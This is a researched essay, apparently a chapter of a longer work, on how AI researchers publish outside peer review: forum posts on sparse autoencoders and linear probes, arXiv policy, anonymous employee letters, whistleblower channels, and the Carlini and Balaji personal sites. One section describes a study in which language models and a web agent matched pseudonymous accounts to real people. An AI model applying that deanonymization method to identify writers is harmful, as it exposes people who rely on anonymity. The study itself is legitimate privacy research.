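The two studies agree, but Smith and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Someone also conceded in a reply under the ICML authors' post that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovering unexpected features.

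### The finding in 2026

Later researchers have mostly accepted the narrow result that SAE features do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), for example, treats it as established. Research on SAEs has continued, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) still tests SAEs with probes on a few features.

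The praise for linear probes has needed more correction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four families of models. Probes trained on one model still worked on its successors, but on an independent set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. DeepMind's AUROC of 0.999 came from other prompts and a different model, so the results don't contradict each other. AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. To block requests, a company must choose a cut-off score, and in the 2026 tests a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both probes and SAEs fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

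The DeepMind team has moved further in the direction it announced in March 2025. In December 2025, it said in another forum post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models in favour of problems where it could measure progress. Nanda (2025) made the same case the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Some readers disagreed, including a commenter who argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by results expected within ten years.

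### Why DeepMind's researchers use the forum

Anthropic and OpenAI both run blogs for informal alignment research. When a LessWrong user suggested that Google DeepMind do the same, a researcher there replied that the team mostly posts such work directly to the two forums. The researcher thought a separate website would do little for readers and would mainly attach the company's brand to the work. Branding can help research reach more people, whether the research is good or bad. The user agreed and withdrew the suggestion. OpenAI agreed to copy its blog posts to the forums, where safety researchers were more likely to see them.

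Posting on a forum does not necessarily avoid company review. A former OpenAI employee said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through blog posts as well as papers for unflattering implications. It is unclear what review DeepMind's forum posts receive. The SAE post is weak evidence of how much criticism Google would allow, because it didn't make any Google product look bad and revealed little that a competitor could use. The tighter publication rules reported a month later were aimed at papers that would make Google's products look bad or help its competitors.

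Staff who are open about failed experiments may still keep quiet about their employer. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński urged worried researchers at AI companies to speak out. A DeepMind researcher who joined a discussion of the idea explained that many hold back because large companies let staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines. Communications departments, the researcher added, often insist on a right to edit podcasts. The researcher says only true things in interviews, but handles controversial points carefully and avoids subjects where they can't say anything worthwhile. Listeners should therefore assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

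Another user answered that this misleads the public, especially if researchers who think the race to build powerful AI is reckless sound cheerful about it. The DeepMind researcher thought this was normal corporate caution and that being able to improve safety from inside the company justified accepting it. This is one person's view of how large companies behave, not a Google policy, and it concerns interviews more than forum posts. In the same comment, the researcher described a provocative tweet as much less serious than an unapproved interview. Current employees who want to say more sometimes post under pseudonyms.

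### What a forum post loses

The DeepMind team could have aimed for a conference. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 AI safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, of which 761, more than a third, were about interpretability. The papers contained almost nothing about the catastrophic risks that motivate much of the field, so researchers who want to write about those risks have fewer precedents to follow.

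Work that stays on a forum is easy to miss. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed AI safety research, left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and notes that its picture is incomplete for that reason. Authors can also lose credit. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* cites Kantamneni and colleagues, but not the DeepMind post, for its statement that SAEs do not consistently beat linear methods. Under that post, a commenter recalled a 2023 project that had already found linear probes to be good classifiers, though prone to learning accidental patterns. Those results had appeared only in a forum post and as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that a separate paper might have brought them more attention.

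This matters more for negative results because so few are published. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that researchers had reported surprisingly few cases of SAEs failing to help with practical tasks. A group that never sees the forum may spend months on an approach that others have already found inadequate.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and concern about existential risk, whose community-building and research reinforce each other, partly on web forums. A newcomer may learn there which problems matter, meet future colleagues and later have their work judged by the same people. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing complain of interpretability newcomers who ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. It adds that members of the Alignment Forum must win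 the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

None of this proves that the SAE discussion was biased. Marks publicly disagreed with the DeepMind authors, who were criticising a method that their own community had favoured. But most people in the thread already accepted that interpretability was worth pursuing, which an outsider might have questioned first.

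### arXiv's limits on position papers

A forum post can reach other scientists if its authors rewrite it for arXiv, the preprint server where many AI papers first appear. LessWrong users have long disagreed about how readily arXiv's moderators accept such conversions. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would now take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Moderators could previously accept them at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv explained that AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. 404 Media quotes arXiv describing low-effort submissions as "little more than annotated bibliographies".

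The SAE experiment would not fall under this rule, because it produced new results. The rule would probably cover an argument about where the field should go, such as the team's December 2025 post. It would also cover "Stochastic Parrots", which its authors could now post there only after the conference had accepted it.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, examined the reasons for the change. They used a language model to classify computer science papers by title and abstract, and software to detect AI-written text. Reviews and position papers were indeed more likely to look AI-written in 2025, at 43.3% against 23.3% for other papers. But they made up only an estimated 4,783 of the papers that looked AI-written, compared with 26,801 others, so banning them does little to reduce the total.

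The burden is also heavier for some topics than others. Elazar and Antoniak classed 59.7% of papers on "safety research" as reviews or position papers, the highest share of any topic they measured. The share in arXiv's machine learning category was 5.7%. The safety label comes from an automatic index and may cover other kinds of safety, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI safety. Someone who wants to publish a critical argument quickly now has more reason to use a forum or a personal website.

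### The case for open comments

Many forum users think journals should copy the forums, not the reverse. A LessWrong user who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on the site wrote that experts discuss a journal article in private but a forum post in public, so forum readers get far more analysis in the same time. Another user said researchers had sometimes told him he might be the first person to read their peer-reviewed papers closely, apart from their collaborators and the referees.

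Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences involve a delay of about three months. Transformer also reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly leave reviewing to ChatGPT. A published paper may have had no more independent checking than a forum post. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample was small and assessed by one person, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, but the checks are evidently uncommon.

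Whether comments are more thorough, as the defenders claim, depends on who comments. The SAE post came from a well-known team, and the site's moderators featured it, partly because it reported negative results so candidly. An unknown author may get no comments, while a conference assigns reviewers to nearly every paper it considers. One LessWrong user who writes for both journals and forums also warned that reviewers would quickly reject much forum work as half-finished or as repeating research its authors had never read.

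Researchers can publish the same work both on the forum and in a paper. Kantamneni and Engels posted early results on the forum, spent the next few months on the paper, and then posted there again to say their findings had become "substantially more negative".

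## Unsigned and pseudonymous posts by current employees

The DeepMind researchers could sign their forum post without much risk because the method they criticised was not a Google product. Employees who criticise their own company have more to lose, and some leave their names off. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which six of them signed as "Anonymous".

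Four of the six anonymous signers worked at OpenAI at the time, and two had left. Five of the seven named signers were also former OpenAI employees: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. Nanda, the only current employee of any company who did, had no complaint about his employer. He said in a comment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*, that he had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

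### What the signers asked for

The signers argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower law did not help much, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
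2. Current and former employees would have a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the last of these "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that such disclosures could themselves be dangerous, and that companies had long let employees warn about AI in public on the one condition that they did not share confidential information. He thought a right to discuss risks without revealing secrets would have been enough.

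The signers had tried to limit this demand by requiring employees to use a company's anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. But the signers did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and Achiam did not want to leave that decision to employees.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. But according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. This falls well short of what the signers wanted, a way to take concerns outside the company.

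### Who vouched for the anonymous signers

The letter does not explain how anyone checked the anonymous signatures, so readers had to rely on the named signatories. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told the New York Times that several current OpenAI employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The report, carried by the NZ Herald, adds that he had been prepared to forfeit equity worth about $1.7 million to criticise OpenAI, which gave readers some reason to believe him. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, Saunders (2024) also described the letter as one that he "and other OpenAI employees" had signed. OpenAI's statement to the Times did not question that its employees had signed. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter's demands, but their endorsement does not confirm where the anonymous signatories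 worked.

Kokotajlo's word was good evidence that the anonymous signers worked at OpenAI, but readers still could not tell what the signers knew. A researcher who had seen worrying test results and an office manager who had only read the news would both have appeared as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details. The one specific complaint it found in the Times story, that Microsoft had tested a new model without proper approval, came from Kokotajlo under his own name, and Microsoft disputed it at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin.

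Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) stated that all six anonymous signers currently worked at OpenAI and that all seven named signers were former employees. Both statements were wrong, and the first made dissent inside OpenAI look greater than the letter showed.

### Anonymous signatures in 2026

Anonymous signatures have since become common. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse military uses of AI that Anthropic had already ruled out, including autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the organisers were outsiders who promised to verify every signature and let signers stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. Verification makes such numbers more credible,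 but it also means someone outside the company may hold a list of names the company would like to see.

The share was lower on "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement about slowing AI development. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 first-day signatures, or 24%, were anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed, so their employees had less reason to sign anonymously.

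One OpenAI employee signed as "Roon", a pseudonym well known on X, so readers can judge that signer by the account's earlier posts.

### Research findings without a name

These letters contain opinions and demands, not research findings. "Stronger Baselines", the leaked draft about Google's chip design system, is still the clearest documented case of company researchers' findings appearing unsigned. The "Shmargaret Shmitchell" byline does not really count, because it did not conceal anyone's identity.

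Nobody knows how many current employees publish findings under pseudonyms, because an employee who tests a public model at home and posts the results this way looks just like a hobbyist. The known cases are mostly those that led to a dispute or whose authors came forward.

Employees also pass information to journalists. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, has collected sixteen cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns this way anonymously. Six concern OpenAI and five concern Elon Musk's xAI. Some bear directly on research. In April 2025, for instance, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. This information is important, but it does not include the data or methods another scientist would need to check the tests.

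AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing" named disclosure. Its collection cannot establish that, because AIWI chose 22 cases from more than 70 and did not count all disclosures of either kind. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

### Checking unsigned work

To trust an unsigned document, a reader needs to know that it is genuine and that its claims are right. A journalist can often confirm that it is genuine, as Reuters did for the "Stronger Baselines" draft, but that does not show that the experiments were sound. Similarly, when a known person vouches for an anonymous person, as Kokotajlo did, readers learn only about the source. The author's identity hardly matters if other people can rerun the work, as the San Diego researchers did with the draft's annealing method.

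Outsiders cannot rerun the work when the evidence is internal, as with the draft's test on Google's private designs. A journalist can still authenticate an internal document, but has more trouble confirming what a source remembers seeing, unless a second insider saw it too. A former employee can still vouch that the writer is an insider and seems honest, but cannot confirm what has happened at the company since they left.

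Cryptography could replace the person who vouches that an anonymous writer is an insider. To make a ring signature, a writer combines their own secret key with other people's public keys, such as those of colleagues, who do not have to take part. Anyone can then verify that a member of the group signed the message, but not which one. The LessWrong post *Today's ring signatures and related tools* demonstrates this with a message that must come from either its author or Edward Snowden. Readers will easily guess that it came from the author, and they could also guess who signed for a small team. The post's author does not expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to join the network that would supply the keys, and warns that the software has not had a formal security audit. Even a flawless ring signature would prove that an insider signed the message, but not that the message is true.

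### How companies find the writer

A company can often narrow down who wrote a post without analysing the text. If the post reveals a result that only six people have seen, all six become suspects, however carefully the author disguised the wording.

When more people knew the information, access records can help an employer identify who leaked it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method could also implicate innocent people, since it doesn't distinguish the leaker from others with access to the same file.

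Once a company suspects someone, it can search that person's past messages. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that before OpenAI fired him, a team went through all of his communications. By his account, the worst it found was the document he had shared with outside researchers, from which he had removed the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. This is only his side, but it suggests that an employee who posts anonymously may still have left evidence in messages at work.

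### Matching accounts to people with language models

Pseudonymous writers also reveal themselves through their style and the details they mention, such as a former job or a favourite conference. Investigators could always use such clues, but the work took hours and was rarely worth the trouble. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could identify writers from these clues.

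For ethical reasons, the researchers mostly used accounts whose owners were already known. In one test, they took people who had linked their LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. In two others, they split each Reddit user's history in two and treated the halves as separate accounts. Language models then summarised the accounts, compared them and either proposed a match or gave no match.

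The researchers measured recall, the share of people the system correctly matched, and precision, the share of its guesses that were right. At 99% precision, one guess in a hundred is wrong.

| Test | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|
| 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users split between film communities | 0% | 2.8% |
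| Reddit users split by date, with a year's gap | Close to 0% | About a third |

In a separate experiment, an AI agent with web access tried to name 338 Hacker News users from edited summaries of their posts. It identified 226 correctly and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

The team made one exception to its rule about known accounts. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried 33 of the interviews and apparently identified nine of the scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves and could not fully verify them. Coauthor Nicholas Carlini works at Anthropic, so a current employee put his name to an awkward finding about his own company's data.

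Lermen and colleagues warn that recall may be lower in real use. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts would. The right answer was also always among the candidates in the main tests. An employer investigating a post might not know whether its author was an employee, and would be more likely to accuse the wrong person.

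But an employer would usually have far fewer than 89,000 candidates, and the method worked better with fewer. At 90% precision, recall was 55% with 89,000 candidates and 68% with 1,000. An employer could also compare a post with its employees' emails and documents, although the study did not test this.

People who have written more are also easier to identify. In the film test, recall at 90% precision rose from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A long record under a pseudonym earns more trust from readers than a single anonymous post, but it also makes the writer easier to identify with this method.

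### Asking outside experts anonymously

Third Opinion is a free service meant for AI company employees who are unsure whether a problem is serious and may not want to publish anything yet. It lets them question independent experts without giving their names. AIWI, then called OAISIS, announced it in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), six months after the Right to Warn letter.

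AIWI's *Third Opinion* page describes the process with an invented employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its safety tests. Tom uses Tor, a network that conceals where a message comes from, to ask, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The staff help him refine this into a question about when companies should publish such tests and what others have done. He and the staff agree on suitable experts, who must promise confidentiality before seeing the question. The staff then pass the experts' answers back to him over several weeks. The service deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

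Tom may not include confidential information or anything that identifies his company. AIWI suggests that users consider whether a knowledgeable colleague could guess who wrote the question, and recommends removing traces of personal writing style. AIWI does not promise complete anonymity, and *Launching Third Opinion*, its announcement on LessWrong, acknowledges that a court could force AIWI to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted.

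These rules avoid much of the danger of sharing findings directly with an outside expert, but they limit what the expert can do. An expert can tell Tom what good practice looks like, but cannot check his company's test results. If the answer depends on a detail Tom has to leave out, the advice may be wrong. An employee who is still worried can get an introduction to a lawyer or support organisation and discuss confidential details with them under legal privilege.

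A survey of employees at leading AI companies offers some evidence of demand for such help. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, described it in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder Karl Koch. About half of the employees doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern, and over 90% could not name a single whistleblower support organisation. Labenz donates to AIWI, which has an obvious interest in showing that people need its services. He also has relevant experience. He consulted friends about weaknesses in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 before taking his concerns to the board, and OpenAI then dismissed him from the testing programme.

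There is much less evidence that people use Third Opinion. AIWI still offers it, but that does not show how many questions it has received or whether the answers changed anything. The experts may use what they learn in their own research but may not reveal that a question came through the service, so readers could not tell if a consultation had led to a published paper.

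## Personal websites: Nicholas Carlini and Suchir Balaji

Researchers willing to sign their criticism can post it on a personal website without anyone else's approval or edits. Nicholas Carlini used his in March 2025 to explain why he was leaving Google DeepMind. He discussed company review of publications but gave readers almost nothing they could check. Suchir Balaji used his in October 2024, after leaving OpenAI, to argue that ChatGPT's use of copyrighted text was probably unlawful. He set out his whole argument, which included no information from inside OpenAI.

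### Carlini's reasons for leaving Google DeepMind

Carlini studies how to attack machine learning systems, so that others can learn to defend them. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and became part of Google DeepMind when the company merged its laboratories. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he announced that he was moving to Anthropic for a year because he no longer believed DeepMind's leaders supported his kind of security and privacy research. He said his colleagues and immediate managers had helped him in every way they could.

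Carlini wrote that the leadership did not share two of his beliefs about publication. He believed that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. He also believed that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without public relations puff or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". Because of these disagreements, he said, getting papers approved had become considerably harder than when he joined.

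This would have been hard to guess from Carlini's publication record. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning research, lists 47 publications under his name, several from 2025. He expected readers to be surprised, and explained that he could write his papers only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say."

Google DeepMind defends its review by citing the hundreds of papers it publishes a year. Some of those are therefore papers that a more cautious author might have given up on. Few researchers are as secure as Carlini, who acknowledged that being able to leave an otherwise fantastic job over something he found "mildly annoying" was a privilege.

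### What Carlini kept internal

The post is a much shorter version of a document that Carlini sent to his colleagues, who also got the details of his complaints and his suggestions for improving the process. He saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing the details.

Carlini, writing under his own name and well placed to know, says that approval had become "more difficult", but not which papers this affected or why. The phrase could describe a request to wait six weeks or a request to drop a paper. His remark about hedging suggests that somebody wanted more cautious wording, but he gives no example of a changed sentence. Readers also can't judge whether Google had good reasons, such as needing time to fix a security flaw.

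A month after the post, the Financial Times reported on DeepMind's tighter publication rules, relying on unnamed researchers. Carlini had already made the general complaint under his own name, though he did not mention an embargo or any blocked paper.

Carlini also considered starting a nonprofit or applying for a university post, but chose another AI company. He spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers. They told him that they kept their methods for training better models private but published safety research, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He conceded that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances, so his move is poor evidence of how freely Anthropic's other researchers can publish. He also advised readers never to trust any company completely.

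Carlini seems to have stayed longer than the year he planned. In mid-2026, the developer Simon Willison noted a report that Carlini was among the Anthropic staff meeting US officials. The assurances may also have held, since he coauthored the 2026 study that matched some of Anthropic's redacted interviews to named scientists.

### Balaji's case against fair use

Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and left in August 2024. He told the New York Times that he had come to believe the company was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did more harm than good. His essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024), is dated 23 October, the day the newspaper published its article about him. He did not claim that OpenAI had stopped him from publishing the essay.

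Developers copy text in order to train a model on it. In the United States, copying a protected work without permission is lawful if it counts as "fair use", which courts decide case by case. The Copyright Act of 1976 tells them to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took
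4. the effect on the work's market or value

Balaji began with the fourth factor, which he considered one of the two most important. He cited a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell about 12% after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions, and the average age of the accounts asking them rose, which suggests fewer newcomers were joining. Shares of Chegg, a homework-help company, fell 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. Balaji added that the study found no similar decline on Reddit, and that he was not claiming OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Stack Overflow or Chegg.

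He also counted lost licence fees as a harm. OpenAI and Google had paid Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and others for data, so he argued that a developer that trained on similar material without paying deprived its owners of income. This argument is partly circular, because owners are entitled to charge for training only if the law requires permission, which is the point in dispute. A company may also buy a licence to get data in a convenient form or to avoid a lawsuit.

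On the first factor, Balaji contrasted ChatGPT with a book critic. A harsh review may hurt a book's sales, but it doesn't replace the book. He thought ChatGPT did its damage mainly by providing substitutes. For example, a programmer who wonders why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004 can ask ChatGPT instead of looking on Stack Overflow, and the answer will serve the same purpose even though the wording differs. Balaji spent little time on the second factor, noting that copyright protects most text on the internet to some degree.

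### How much of an answer comes from the training data

The third factor can favor either side, because a developer copies whole works to train a model, but the model's output seldom reproduces any of them. Balaji thought it was too generous to look only for copied passages, since copyright protects an author's creative choices as well as the exact words. He tried to measure how much of the information in those choices reaches the output.

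His unit was the bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice. The average information in a text is its entropy, written H, and it is low when the text is easy to predict. If X is the training data and Y is the model's output, the information they share is:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) measures how unpredictable the output is to someone who does not know which data the developer used. H(Y|X) measures how unpredictable it still is once the data are known. The difference is what the data contributed. Balaji divided this by the information in the training data to get the relative mutual information, or RMI:

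RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

Nobody can calculate H(Y) in practice, because it covers the outputs of models trained on every possible dataset. Balaji therefore assumed that it was at least as large as H(X), which gives a minimum:

RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

If ordinary English contains 0.95 bits per character, a value Balaji used, and a model's answer contains only 0.19, then by this measure at least 80% of the answer (1 − 0.19/0.95) corresponds to information in the training data. The true entropy of English is uncertain. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave an early estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, and those values would change the result to 68% or 85%.

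Balaji illustrated the idea by training GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on some of Shakespeare's works. After training on each passage once, the model wrote new but incoherent lines. After five times, it mixed memorised and new text, and after ten, it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*. For a few sample answers from ChatGPT, he estimated that 73% to 94% of the output corresponded to information in the training data.

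These percentages depend heavily on the assumption about H(Y). Developers use human ratings to make ChatGPT's answers more reliable, which also makes them more predictable, and Balaji acknowledged that his figures could be too high for this reason. If H(Y) in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the result would be (0.5 − 0.19)/0.95, or 33%.

The shortcut can be very wrong. A good model answers "4" every time it is asked for the sum of two and two, so H(Y|X) is zero and the formula gives 100%. But a model trained on almost any other collection of text would give the same answer, so H(Y) is also close to zero and the answer reveals almost nothing about which data the developer used.

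The measure also doesn't distinguish expression, which copyright protects, from facts, which anyone can use. It compares an answer with the whole training set, so it can't show that ChatGPT took anything from a particular author. Balaji called the analysis "pretty rough" and concluded only that the amount was not trivial. That conclusion is easier to defend than the percentages, but the information still may not be the kind copyright protects.

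Direct tests for copied text give narrower but clearer evidence. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman et al., 2024) tested how much memorised text OpenAI's model and others would reproduce. It found that larger models reproduced more, especially those with over 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training.

### OpenAI's reply and the lawyers' objections

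OpenAI answered that it trained its models on publicly available data, and that fair use and long-standing precedents protected this. It called the principle "fair to creators, necessary for innovators, and critical for U.S. competitiveness." The statement, which Meyer (2024) quotes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, did not discuss Balaji's evidence or his calculation. Meyer also pointed out that Balaji was not a lawyer and that many copyright lawyers thought the fair use defence should succeed.

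One of them, Matthew Sag, had made the opposing case earlier that year in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (Sag, 2024). He argues that training is generally a "non-expressive use", because the developer copies works to extract patterns, not to show the authors' words to new readers. He therefore considers training likely to be fair, as long as the model does not reproduce the original expression. Sag has since filed a brief supporting OpenAI's position in court.

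Sag's distinction exposes a weakness in the Stack Overflow example. The reason a computer gets 0.30000000000000004 is a fact, and a rival website could explain it in its own words without owing anybody money, even if it took all of Stack Overflow's visitors. The 12% fall in traffic is good evidence that ChatGPT competes with Stack Overflow, but copyright law does not forbid competition alone.

Some experts nevertheless agreed with Balaji. Jacqueline Charlesworth's *Generative AI’s Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025) also rejects the fair use defence, including the claim that a model learns only information that copyright does not cover. Ed Newton-Rex had resigned as head of audio at Stability AI in 2023 over much the same objection, that models can produce works that compete with those they trained on.

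### What US courts decided in 2025 and 2026

American judges have since ruled on several of the questions in Balaji's essay:

| Case | Decision | AI system | Was the training fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | February 2025, upheld on appeal September 2026 | Legal search engine | No |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | June 2025 | Claude | Yes, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |
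| Kadrey v. Meta | June 2025 | Llama | Yes, on the evidence the authors presented |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | No ruling by early November 2026 | ChatGPT | Undecided |

The Anthropic ruling clearly went against Balaji's position on the first factor. Judge William Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype (2025), a copyright blog, disputes this, arguing that however impressive the technology, a use is legally transformative only if it relates back to the original work, as a parody or a review does. Alsup treated the pirated copies separately, a distinction Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) makes in its headline, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over those copies.

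Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta the same week but was much more receptive to Balaji's idea of market harm. He thought a flood of AI-written books could damage the market for human ones even if no output resembled a particular book, a theory known as market dilution. Meta won because the authors offered little evidence of such damage. Both judges rejected the argument about lost licence fees. Law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee the next month that federal judges disagreed sharply on the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each ruling also depended on the evidence in its own case.

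The appeal in the Ross case led to the first decision on AI training by a federal appeals court. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, with questions based on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the copying was not fair use.

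Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, but the court looked at what the finished product was for. The court judged Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Ross had conceded at the hearing that its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user "at some level", the law firm Sterne Kessler reported. Balaji had proposed a similar test when he asked whether ChatGPT's answers replace the works it learned from.

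The two courts in the Ross case also split over the third factor, much as Balaji had predicted, though neither tried to measure information in bits. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that the factor favored Ross because the search engine's output contained no headnotes. The appeals court found that it favored Thomson Reuters because Ross had copied more than it needed and could instead have written its questions from millions of free judicial opinions.

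ChatGPT is a harder case than a search engine built to replace one product. Ross's system only returned passages from court opinions. Bibas stressed in 2025 that "only non-generative AI" was before him, as the law firm FKKS noted. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes involve relatively little creativity. Campaigners still read the appeal ruling as important for chatbots. Kevin Madigan (2026) welcomed it in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance complained in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the ruling did "a disservice to fair use".

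The New York Times case will test Balaji's argument most directly, because it concerns ChatGPT itself. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government has sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability. The news organisations reply that the companies want to copy entire articles freely. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a middle position, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The foundation thinks the training was probably fair, but that it probably isn't fair for ChatGPT to fetch web pages and reproduce them in its answers. Balaji's essay dealt only with the training data.

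### What the two websites gave readers

Neither researcher published internal data. Carlini had direct experience of DeepMind's review but chose to keep the details private. Balaji had helped gather OpenAI's training data, according to the New York Times, but he wrote only that ChatGPT's data was "not publicly known" and argued from public studies. This probably kept him from breaching his confidentiality obligations. He also left out details an insider could best supply, such as how often OpenAI had trained its models on the same text, which by his own account affects how much they memorise.

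Neither page went through peer review. Balaji's readers could follow his links, test his assumptions and compare his reasoning with later rulings. A good referee would probably have questioned the assumption about H(Y) before publication, and a coauthor trained in law might have distinguished facts from expression. Only people inside Google could check Carlini's complaint against the record.

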